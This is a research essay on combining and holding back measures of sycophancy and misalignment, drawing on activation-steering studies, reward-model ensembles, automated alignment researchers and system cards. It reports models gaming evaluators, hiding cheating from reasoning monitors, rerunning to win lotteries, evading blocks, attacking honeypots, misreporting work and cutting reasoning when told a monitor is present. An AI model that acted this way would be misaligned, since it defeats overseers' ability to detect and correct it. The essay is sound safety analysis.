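A direction can predict misalignment without contributing to it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested causation by intervening on the activations of Qwen2.5-14B.

To find the relevant directions, Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, attributing it once to a dangerously reckless speaker and once to a careful one. Differences in the activations could therefore come only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to extract a persona subspace, a small set of directions, before any harmful fine-tuning and without using a judge to sort answers.

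Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations throughout training. The rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

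This is strong evidence that the subspace has a causal role in this model, but weaker evidence that it represents misalignment specifically, because the intervention also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad advice. Nadaf couldn't tell whether the intervention had removed misalignment or the ability to play a bad character at all. The experiment also used only one model, and the misalignment labels came from a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B.

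The subspace also mattered less after training. Removing it only while an already misaligned model wrote its answers eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. A developer who measured a finished model by this subspace alone could therefore miss other sources of the behavior.

### Directions that exist before post-training

Post-training can't have created a direction that already exists in the base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They could build working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, although humor developed much more slowly than evil. As a control, they built vectors from the same answers with randomly shuffled labels. Neither these vectors nor random directions noticeably raised the trait scores, and the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger.

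Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the fully post-trained model. This suggests that such directions keep some of their meaning, which matters to a developer who wants to compute a sycophancy direction before training and use it afterwards. But the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about .3 with those from the end of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the vectors for evil had almost no effect on the post-trained version, except for the latest ones.

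Steering is also an incomplete test of a measure. Even if pushing the activations along a direction raises the judge's ratings of sycophancy, the more sycophantic of two unsteered assistants may not have the higher projection onto that direction.

### Independence from the reward and from the labels

A developer can keep an internal measure out of training by fixing the direction beforehand and never rewarding or selecting a model for its projection. The measure is then a held-out method, but it can still contain a judge's errors. All four lines of work above relied on contrasting prompts and on a judge, though at different points:

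| Study | How the researchers obtained the direction | Where a judge's opinion enters |
|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | answers to contrasting prompts | choice of answers, and scoring of steered output |
| Ma and colleagues | answers to contrasting prompts | both ends of the scale |
| Nghiem and colleagues | activations before any answer | misalignment rates used to fit and test the monitor |
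| Nadaf | identical text with different speakers | misalignment rates used to test the intervention |

Suppose the judge that gave the reward mistakes polite objections for candor, and the same judge, or one with the same bias, also chose the answers used to compute the persona vector. Training then teaches the assistant to object politely, which moves its activations in the direction labeled less sycophantic. The projection improves along with the judge rating, even though training never used the projection.

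Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a case where such agreement would mislead. They built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B. GPT-4.1-mini chose the answers used to build the vectors and later rated the model's play. Steering toward altruism worked as expected. In a game where the model divides $100, its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55, and the judge's ratings rose too.

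Steering toward forgiveness also raised the judge's ratings in every game, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In a game about trusting a partner who had betrayed the model before, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. The judge rated this as highly forgiving. Steering adds the vector to the activations, so it raises the projection by construction. The judge's ratings and the projection would therefore both indicate more forgiveness while the choices indicated less, and a developer who went with the majority would reach the wrong conclusion. Sun and Zhang point out the possible circularity of using one judge for both purposes.

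Training can also target an internal measure. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes using trait vectors, built from answers that a judge had filtered, to help shape the reward. Earlier results summarized by Nadaf indicate that training against an internal monitor can remove the monitor's signal without removing the behavior.

### Disagreements an internal measure could settle

A developer may find that the judge rating has improved but the flip rate hasn't. Activations from the end of the user's message can help explain why, because the assistant hasn't started its reply at that point, so the reply's phrasing can't affect them. If the projection there hasn't changed either, the training has probably changed little besides how the assistant phrases its replies.

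This works only if the direction doesn't come from the judge's labels. A developer could instead take conversations where a user disputes a correct answer and have a program sort them by whether the model abandoned or maintained it. An answer key would then define the trait. Such a direction may not exist in every model, though, as the title of *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* suggests.

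Activations could also help when an assistant has a low flip rate in tests but users complain that it agrees with everything. The developer can compare projections from the tests with projections from real disputes on similar topics. Higher values in real use would suggest that the tests understate the problem, perhaps because the assistant recognizes when it is being tested. Real users also write differently from scripted ones, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it doesn't require rating the replies. It complements experiments that suppress a model's recognition of tests.

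An internal measure adds less information when self-report and flip rate disagree. If an assistant describes itself as independent but abandons 30% of its correct answers under pushback, the flip rate already shows that the description is wrong for those questions.

The projection could add the most in disputes without an answer key, where the alternatives are a judge and human raters. The developer would first test, on the newly trained model, whether the projection predicts which correct answers the model will abandon. If it does, the developer has some reason to trust it in arguments about plans or opinions too. This assumes that caving in on facts and on opinions is the same tendency, which human ratings of a sample of those arguments would test.

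## Optimizing every method, or holding one back

A developer who can measure sycophancy by all four methods has to decide which to train on. Training on all four makes it harder for the assistant to earn good scores with one trick, but leaves no score that training didn't target to use as a check. Holding one back keeps that check, but the assistant then can't learn from what may be the most accurate signal.

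Most experiments on this question combine evaluators of a single kind, such as several reward models or several judges, which all score the same replies. These experiments are good evidence about errors the evaluators share, but they can't show what would happen to a questionnaire, a judge rating, a flip rate and a projection if a developer trained on all of them.

### Reward models with the same habits

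In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether using several reward models at once prevents over-optimization. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same data, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models in each set of 25 were almost equally accurate on new examples from the same source. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

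When two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of the same 16 replies, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning on one reward model reduced their agreement further. A developer who compared several reward models during training could therefore notice growing disagreement and suspect over-optimization.

Averaging five reward models with different pretraining also improved the results. On the summarization task, a larger reward model rated the summaries chosen by the average above the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for summaries chosen by a single reward model.

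Averaging the five reward models did not correct biases they all shared. In the human data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After reinforcement learning on the average reward, about half the replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves replies so far from the human-rated examples that every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong way. The reward models would then agree, so checking for disagreement would not reveal the error.

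The study also compared two evaluators that had not supplied rewards during training. One was the larger reward model, which had learned from the same preference data as the other reward models. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen this data and was prompted to compare replies. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimization when PaLM 2 did the rating, so the larger reward model probably shared some of the errors that training had exploited. The reward models were small and are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the comparison illustrates why keeping an evaluator out of training isn't enough if it learned from the same data as the evaluators used in training.

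### Judges that accept a confident wrong answer

Reward models that differ only in their random seed are closely related. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, combined models from different developers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. An evaluator read each solution, without seeing the true answer, and then the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability of the evaluator answering "Yes".

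This worked well at first, even though the evaluator was the model in training. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the true answers as the reward. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's solutions repeated the final answer many times or declared it to be "the only logical conclusion". Rentschler and Roberts think the model was exploiting the evaluator's tendency to agree with whatever it reads.

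They then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again. The model had learned to write in ways that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

When the evaluator was given the true answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable instead of collapsing, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This is evidence for using some accurate information in training instead of saving all of it for a final test. However, the researchers could see the collapse only because they computed accuracy from an answer key that the reward had not used.

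A developer could try the same remedy for sycophancy by giving the judge the correct verdict in a small share of factual disputes. It is an open question whether this would also make the judge harder to fool in arguments about plans or opinions.

### Automated researchers and a hidden benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, separated the scores used for optimization from those used for checking. Their automated researchers are Claude Opus 4.8 agents that look for training methods to reduce one failure at a time, such as sycophancy or deception. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method trains a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program evaluates the result.

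The agents try to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator computes how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then takes the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks gets about 17%, whereas the ordinary average would be 34%. If the score on any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

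The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. For each failure, there was also another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The one for sycophancy tests how a model responds when a user keeps pushing a false assumption over several turns. The final check used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested, and a judge rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10.

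For all ten failures, the method with the best combined score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect, the chance of this would be roughly one in a thousand. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which they note left the Petri audit as the only real test of the chosen ones. In the audit, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure, at conversation lengths of one, three and five turns. They also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

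This is careful work, but the hidden benchmark was only partly separate from the others. It had to test the same mechanism, and for some failures it was another part of the same benchmark. For power seeking, it used different games from the same collection. Language models scored many of the benchmarks, and a language model also judged the audit, so errors that judges share could affect the target scores, the hidden benchmark and the audit. The comparison did not include a self-report or an internal measure. Chen and colleagues also note that they didn't check whether the gains would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and that all these tests are only proxies for behavior in deployment.

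### One target compared with several

Chen and colleagues also let agents optimize a single benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the target benchmark, but it closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, had a similar result. Three teams each optimized for a different benchmark and improved on it. Each team's winning method left the average score on the benchmarks that team had not seen within .03 of the untrained model's. Many of the highest-scoring methods just made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and a separate check had to reject these methods.

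Supporters of training on many measures can cite these runs, because training on several targets together produced gains on a hidden benchmark, while training on a single target mostly didn't. Supporters of holding measures back can also cite them, because the 70.9% result would have looked like a success without the hidden benchmarks.

More optimization on several targets also brought diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for reducing deception, taken from different points in the ranking. The untrained model had an audit rating of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method near the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4 and the top method to 5.7, which is no better given the uncertainty. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method improved the rating by 6.2 points and the top method by 6.6. Models may have learned all they can from the target benchmarks by that point, or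 models this small may be unable to become much safer. The audits covered only four methods for each of the two failures, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

### When the audit becomes the target

In two longer experiments, Chen and colleagues had agents optimize the audit ratings directly. For each of two larger open models, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten ratings at once, including those for sycophancy and deception. The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for one model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the other. These improvements are weaker evidence than the earlier audit results, because the agents chose methods that improved these same ratings.

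Chen and colleagues expected the agents to find undesirable ways of improving the ratings, so they added several checks. They rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests, showed more signs of recognizing a test, produced garbled text or became significantly worse on one of the ten ratings. In the run on the smaller model, the refusal check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The version with the highest combined score, 48.02, failed this check, and the best accepted version scored 21.61.

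The refusal check measures a different trait that training should not have changed, in line with Campbell and Fiske's idea of discriminant validity. But the refusal ratings came from the same conversations as the audit scores, as did the ratings of whether the model recognized a test. The test-recognition ratings are based on visible signs, such as mentions of a test, and the results for recent Claude models show how misleading these signs can be.

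The same method worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 was the automated researcher for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, the best version scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model (here higher is better). Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions and kept the one that scored best on that audit, so the gap between this version and the released model could be larger on an unrelated test.

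### Selecting on a test and training on it

Alignment researchers have debated a numerical example that shows why it matters how a developer uses a test. Suppose only 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the values and behavior the developer intended. Suppose also that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Among 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

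A developer can get this 50% by training one model after another, each on a random idea, until one passes. Since 18% of the models pass, this takes about 5.6 attempts on average.

Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. If a small change to a misaligned model's weights would make it pass, training will probably make that change. Every model then passes, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at the original 10%. This figure depends on how training changes the weights and how easy the test is to circumvent, whereas the 50% follows from arithmetic alone.

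Both developers apply optimization pressure, but the one who trains on the test gets more information from it. That developer uses the test repeatedly to push the weights toward whatever improves the result, while the one who discards models gets only a single pass or fail for each finished model.

A second test can help a lot, provided it makes different mistakes. If it is also 90% accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 8.1 of the 10 aligned models pass both tests, but only 0.9 of the 90 misaligned ones do. The share of aligned models among those that pass both rises to 90%. If the second test always errs when the first one does, it adds nothing:

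| When the first test errs, the second | Aligned models passing both | Misaligned models passing both | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| errs 10% of the time (independent errors) | 8.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| errs half the time | 8.5 | 4.5 | 65% |
| always errs | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The extra certainty also requires more training runs. If the two tests' errors are independent, only 9% of models pass both, so the developer needs about 11 runs on average to get one that does.

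A developer could also train on one test and use the other only for selection. If training makes the first test useless without improving the models, selecting with a second test that has independent errors still raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%. If the second test has exactly the same errors, any change that lets a misaligned model pass the first test also lets it pass the second, so the chance stays at 10% even though the second test was held out.

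### The case for training on many methods

Developers already train on imperfect measures of good behavior, such as a judge's verdict on a reply or a user's thumbs-up. Without such training, there would be no assistant to evaluate. Supporters of training on many methods argue that the practical choice is between better and worse measures, and that it would be strange to train on the weak ones and leave out the best.

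They also argue that the more the methods differ, the harder it becomes to cheat on all of them. A candid tone wouldn't lower the flip rate, and stubbornness would fail a test of whether the assistant accepts good evidence. An assistant would need a separate trick for each method, so actually becoming less sycophantic might be easier to learn. A way to cheat on all the methods may exist, but training may never reach it because it proceeds in small steps.

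The single-benchmark experiments by Chen and colleagues support this argument, since an isolated target was much easier to satisfy without a general change in behavior. But Rentschler and Roberts found that one style of writing fooled most of the four evaluators in their study, so diversity among methods can't be taken for granted. The argument holds only if no single trick works on every method, and recognizing tests could be such a trick.

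Training can also improve the models themselves, which the numerical example left out. In terms of odds,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on a test may lower the last factor to 1, but it may also raise the odds before the test. Suppose training on the first test makes it uninformative but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Passing a second, held-out test with independent errors multiplies those odds by 9, to 13.5 to 1, which is a 93% chance of alignment. Keeping both tests out of training would have given 90% and required far more attempts. If training had raised the share only to 30%, the result would have been 79%, worse than keeping both tests out. In this example, training on the first test produces a final model that is more likely to be aligned only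 if it raises the share above 50%, the share that selecting on that test would have achieved.

Supporters also distinguish between responses to a detected failure. Penalizing the model rewards any change that avoids detection, including concealment. A developer can instead fix the task that led to the behavior, discard the affected examples, or write down the principle the model violated and train it to reason from that. These responses seem less likely to teach concealment, but how much less needs to be tested.

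### The case for holding one back

The main objection to training on every method is that nobody could tell whether it had worked. The scores would be good whether the model had learned to behave well, because that was the easiest way to satisfy all the methods, or had found a way around them all. Supporters have a plausible theory about which of these happens, but they have not held back a method that could test it.

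Training against even a single method can hide a trait without removing it. OpenAI researchers penalized a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning about programming tasks. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning. The researchers detected this because they could also check whether the model's programs really solved the tasks. With only the reasoning monitor, they would have seen cheating apparently disappear.

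*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that do alignment research. Training agents to produce research that people approve of removes the mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those people are least likely to catch. Similarly, a model trained to do well on all four methods may have fewer failures, but those that remain will tend to be ones all four methods miss.

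Bowkis and colleagues also warn that an overall safety assessment can be far too confident even if every result in it is correct, because several results may depend on the same assumption but be counted as independent. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such a mistake. With a very capable AI system, the first clear evidence of it might be serious harm after release, so developers can't rely on correcting it later. This is an argument about future systems and not an experimental result, but a panel of similar judges already risks counting the same evidence twice.

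Another concern is that developers may first train on a good detector to remove minor faults, such as careless work or flattery. If a later model deliberately pursues a hidden goal, they will need the same detector to notice, but the earlier training may have made it useless.

Defenders of training on every measure answer that held-out scores are not the only possible evidence, because researchers can also reason about what a training method rewards and how much room it leaves for concealment. The defenders also compare training a model to raising children, since parents don't avoid teaching honesty in some situations just to save those situations for a later test. The comparison has limits, because parents see their children for years in situations that nobody arranged as a test. Even people who favor training on many measures admit that intuitions about the outcome of a training run are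 often wrong.

Most people who favor training on many methods also want to keep some in reserve, and those who insist on a reserve accept that developers must train on something. The two sides disagree about what to do when a developer has few good methods and holding any of them back makes training worse.

### Which methods to train on and which to reserve

One answer is that methods differ in how much information they lose when a developer trains on them, and in how much that training changes the trait. A method is a poor target if a model can satisfy it without changing the trait. A questionnaire is the clearest case, because an assistant can learn to deny being sycophantic without changing how it treats users. Training on the questionnaire would therefore remove whatever information it provided and do little to reduce sycophancy.

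A flip rate based on an answer key is a better target. To lower it, the assistant has to keep more correct answers under pushback, which is part of what the developer wants. The developer would also have to add cases where the user is right, so that the assistant doesn't become stubborn. But the same qualities make the flip rate valuable as a check. A developer could train on disputes about some subjects and reserve others for testing. This would help detect an assistant that had learned only the trained subjects, but not one that had learned to recognize scripted users, because it would do well on both sets.

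Internal measures are strong candidates to hold back. Training against an internal monitor can remove the monitor's signal without removing the behavior, and few other methods can reveal what the assistant conceals in its answers. Internal measures are useful only if their labels don't come from the judge that gave the reward.

The timing of training on a test also matters. Early in training, a weak model may be unable to recognize the test or guess its purpose, so training on it may shape the trait itself, whereas a more capable model might learn only how to pass. If early habits persist, a developer could train on a method early and accept that it will reveal little about the finished model. But researchers have barely measured whether these habits persist, and if they don't, the developer loses the check and gains nothing.

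Whether to hold a method back can also depend on the developer's budget. A held-out method can signal a problem, but this improves the outcome only if the developer can respond. A developer that can afford only one training run and intends to release the result regardless might do better to train on every method it has. A held-out method is far more valuable if the developer can return to an earlier version of the model and change the later stages of training, which is much cheaper than starting again.

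### How selection wears out a held-out method

A held-out method stops being held out once the developer acts on its result. The first problem is luck, which makes the best of many candidates look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare their agents with human researchers, because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the humans couldn't revise their proposals. If 150 equally good methods had normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring one would on average score more than 2.5 standard errors above its true value.

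Some of the agents exploited luck on purpose. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat, and 26 of these just reran the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three for its failure. Retesting the winner on new questions removes this kind of bias, but not the effect of a judge's consistent errors.

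Selection also pushes a model toward the limit of what a check tolerates. In the longer experiments, a version failed the refusal check only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above a set limit. For the smaller model, the limit was 1.024 and the winner's interval ran from 1.024 to 1.071. The winner passed, but its average was 1.047, against 1.011 for the untrained model, so it probably refuses somewhat more. In the main experiments, scores on an instruction-following test also fell for all ten chosen methods. Each drop was within its margin of error, so all ten passed, but drops in all ten are unlikely to be chance.

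The 50% in the earlier example depends on each new idea being an independent draw. In practice, a developer reads the failed conversations, forms a theory about what went wrong, and changes the training data. This may fix the trait, or only the symptom that the held-out method detected. After several rounds, the method has guided training even though no reward used it. This effect is slower than that of training directly on the score, and machine-learning researchers routinely choose between models in this way without ruining their tests. But it grows with the number of rounds and with how much detail the developer sees, and a list of failed conversations reveals far more than a pass or fail.

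Training ideas may also share a fault. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that all of a developer's ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. The test is 90% accurate, as before, and its errors on different models are independent. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out, leaving the chance at 10%. If the first two fail and the third passes, the chance is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying will almost certainly get a pass eventually, even if every idea is bad.

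A reader therefore can't interpret a passing result without knowing how many attempts came before it. Real ideas are neither fully independent nor all good or bad together, so the true chance lies between the two calculations. The developer should at least publish every use of the held-out method, including the failures. It would be better to use one measure to choose among candidates and another for a single final test, much as Chen and colleagues did in their main experiments. In their longer runs the audit became a target, so it could no longer serve as the final test, and they would have needed a new one.

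### Training against one method and testing the others

Experiments are needed to determine how much training on one method damages another. One proposal from the debate is to collect several methods for detecting a misbehavior and train a model against one of them. Researchers would then measure how much less often the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods have become at detecting the misbehavior that remains.

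Both measurements are necessary because a method can flag fewer cases either when the model has improved or when the method misses more of them. Suppose an assistant gives in to the user in 1,000 test conversations, and a judge flags 800 of them. After training against the activations, the assistant gives in only 400 times. If the judge flags 320 of those, its detection rate is still 80%, so the training hasn't made it less effective. If it flags 120, the rate has fallen to 30%, and the training has taught the assistant to give in in ways the judge is less likely to detect. A developer who looked only at the number of flagged conversations would prefer the second outcome.

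For sycophancy, a full version would need at least four training runs from the same starting model, one against each method, and a control run with an unrelated reward. After each run, the researchers would measure the trait by all four methods. They would also need independent evidence of when the assistant had given in, such as factual disputes that people had checked and that weren't used for the flip rate. Self-reports and average projections don't show which conversations were sycophantic, so for these methods the researchers could test whether the scores still rank many versions of the assistant correctly.

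The results would form a table of how much training on each method degrades the others. The table may not be symmetrical. For example, training on the judge rating might ruin the questionnaire, while training on the questionnaire barely affects the judge rating. The table would be more informative than correlations across existing models because it would measure which errors training can exploit together. A developer could also use it to choose which method to hold back, by finding the one that degrades least when training targets the others.

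No published study appears to have run this full experiment for one trait and four unlike methods, but several have run parts of it. Eisenstein and colleagues optimized against one reward model and scored the results with others. Reward models that shared its pretraining overrated the results more than those that didn't, but all the evaluators rated text. In single-benchmark runs, Chen and colleagues found that improvement on one behavioral test carried over little to others, but they didn't measure whether other detection methods got worse. OpenAI's experiment with written reasoning tracked only one monitor and the actual cheating.

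The experiment wouldn't take a prohibitive amount of compute, at least for small models. The automated researchers trained each candidate for about half an hour on a single GPU, and five runs are very few compared with the 1,601 methods they proposed. Getting a trustworthy record of when the assistant still gives in is harder. An answer key can provide one for factual disputes, but for flattery or agreement about personal decisions, researchers would have to rely on human ratings, which may share some of the errors the experiment is meant to find.

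## How developers combine methods, and how reserved ones leak into training

Developers have to judge new models before anyone has run that experiment. Their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, show what evidence they use.

### Anthropic's assessments of Claude

Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, draws on reports from pilot use, automated monitoring, a review of training data, an automated behavioral audit and the model's own review of the assessment. The audit produces judge ratings, like the sycophancy score for Opus 5. Anthropic also examines activations, mainly to learn whether a model recognizes tests. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the internal signs of this recognition in the Opus 4.6 assessment modestly increased some misaligned behavior. The model's review of the assessment is the closest of these methods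 to a self-report, but it doesn't score the model's traits.

These sources can expose different errors, since people in a pilot use the model for real work, while the audit tests it in invented situations that rarely come up. But they don't form a multitrait-multimethod matrix, because they don't all measure the same traits. If a pilot user complains about a deleted file and a judge finds little flattery, the two results neither support nor contradict each other.

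In its summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6. The summary groups results by trait, so readers can't tell whether the improvement appeared under more than one method. Anthropic qualifies the result with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, a fault that training against flattery could easily produce. Checking for this kind of fault is part of what Campbell and Fiske's discrimination requirement calls for.

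A developer's overall risk rating can't replace a comparison of methods. Sonnet 5 improved on most alignment measures, but Anthropic rates its alignment risk, though very low, as higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, presumably because a more capable model can do more harm. Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model it had already assessed as posing very low risk, and reports no new concerning properties. If both assessments missed the same problem, comparing the two models would not reveal it.

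### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), comes mainly from behavioral tests. In one, the model is working in a simulated office when a second model blocks one of its commands as unsafe. In another, the model meets a barrier in the environment itself, such as a message denying access. In a third, the model is given extremely hard hacking exercises along with a honeypot, an easier target outside the assignment that also contains a solution. OpenAI built this test after earlier models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while working on similar exercises.

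| What counts as a failure | Relation to Astra's training | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around the second model's block | OpenAI built the test after training | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a barrier in the environment | OpenAI built the test after training | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking the honeypot | no honeypot training aimed at this test, but training penalized cheating on other tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
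| Causing harm in workplace tasks, such as an unauthorized purchase | OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with such actions | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Two more tests compare a model's claims about its work with what it did. In programming tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol's rate of failing to disclose this was ten times Astra's. These tests come close to comparing self-report with behavior, but each claim is about a single task rather than a lasting tendency. The card's alignment section includes no questionnaire, no trait score from activations and no test of sycophancy.

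On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training. Astra can't have learned to pass those tests during training. But the alignment section doesn't mention whether any score influenced the choice between versions. OpenAI did require Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before making them widely available inside the company.

A test that was new for one model may not be new for the next. On 22 September, OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on updated versions of several of these tests. The update changed the scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol now tried to get around the block in 7.3% of runs instead of 5%. Readers therefore need to know which version of each test was used and how it relates to each model's training.

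Astra never attacked OpenAI's honeypot, but outside testers got less reassuring results. The AISI simulated hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside its assignment, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

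The difference may come from the instructions or from the type of target. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. OpenAI cautions that the zero on its honeypot test is limited evidence about other tasks. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo gave Astra's low rates little weight because the testing period was short and Astra often mentioned being evaluated.

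### Written reasoning as a further source of evidence

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. The CoT can reveal motives that a behavioral measure can't. For example, when an assistant abandons a correct answer, its CoT might contain the sentence "The user is wrong, but agreeing will make them happier."

This evidence is valuable only if training hasn't rewarded or penalized the reasoning. If a grader lowers the score for that sentence, the assistant may learn to give in without writing down why, as the model in OpenAI's earlier experiment learned to hide its cheating. Written reasoning can serve as a held-out method, but a developer can easily spoil it by mistake because it appears in the same transcript as the answer.

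OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had previously given its models. Both models continued each task from the same point. An automated monitor used the model's reasoning to judge whether its behavior was misaligned, and rated the severity from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at severity 3 or higher and Astra 34 times.

That difference is too large to be chance, but the monitor may also have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehavior. OpenAI's other tests, in which a monitor had to detect various properties of a model's behavior, show that this concern is realistic. The monitor was given the model's reasoning, its actions, or both, and OpenAI compared its answers with known outcomes. With only the reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. It also did worse on Astra at most output lengths when it had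 both, but better when it had only the actions.

Astra probably improved, since it also did better on tests where failures are visible in its actions, but the 53% drop in flags is not a reliable measure of how much. OpenAI's comparison of the three monitors is useful because it checks each source of evidence against a known answer, as a developer would need to do for the four measurements of a trait.

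OpenAI is still investigating what caused the decline in what Astra's reasoning reveals, but is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place. In one test, researchers told Astra to attack the honeypot. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt revealed that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none for some of its successful attacks. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack.

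Astra is also better than Sol at controlling its reasoning when asked. In passages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), it followed instructions about the style or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol. Keeping reasoning out of the reward therefore protects it from one kind of damage, but doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the related objection that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

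### How Anthropic exposed reasoning to the reward

In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic refers to its practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought. The company has nevertheless exposed reasoning to the training signal several times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents. (Redwood is an AI safety research organization.)

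The first involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have resulted from unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all. The second was a technical error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. The third was a technical error that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

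Exposure means that the process computing the reward received the reasoning along with the answer. It doesn't show how often the reasoning changed the reward. Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself and, according to Redwood, acknowledges that accidental optimization pressure can make evaluations misleading. Redwood adds that the company's risk report relies little on written reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority.

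Redwood's main criticism is that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the earlier error in Opus 4.6 so that the same thing couldn't happen again. Redwood says it is speculating about the cause, but it suspects that many teams built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that it would have taken one person a few hours to notice the larger error and a couple of weeks to build a fairly reliable check.

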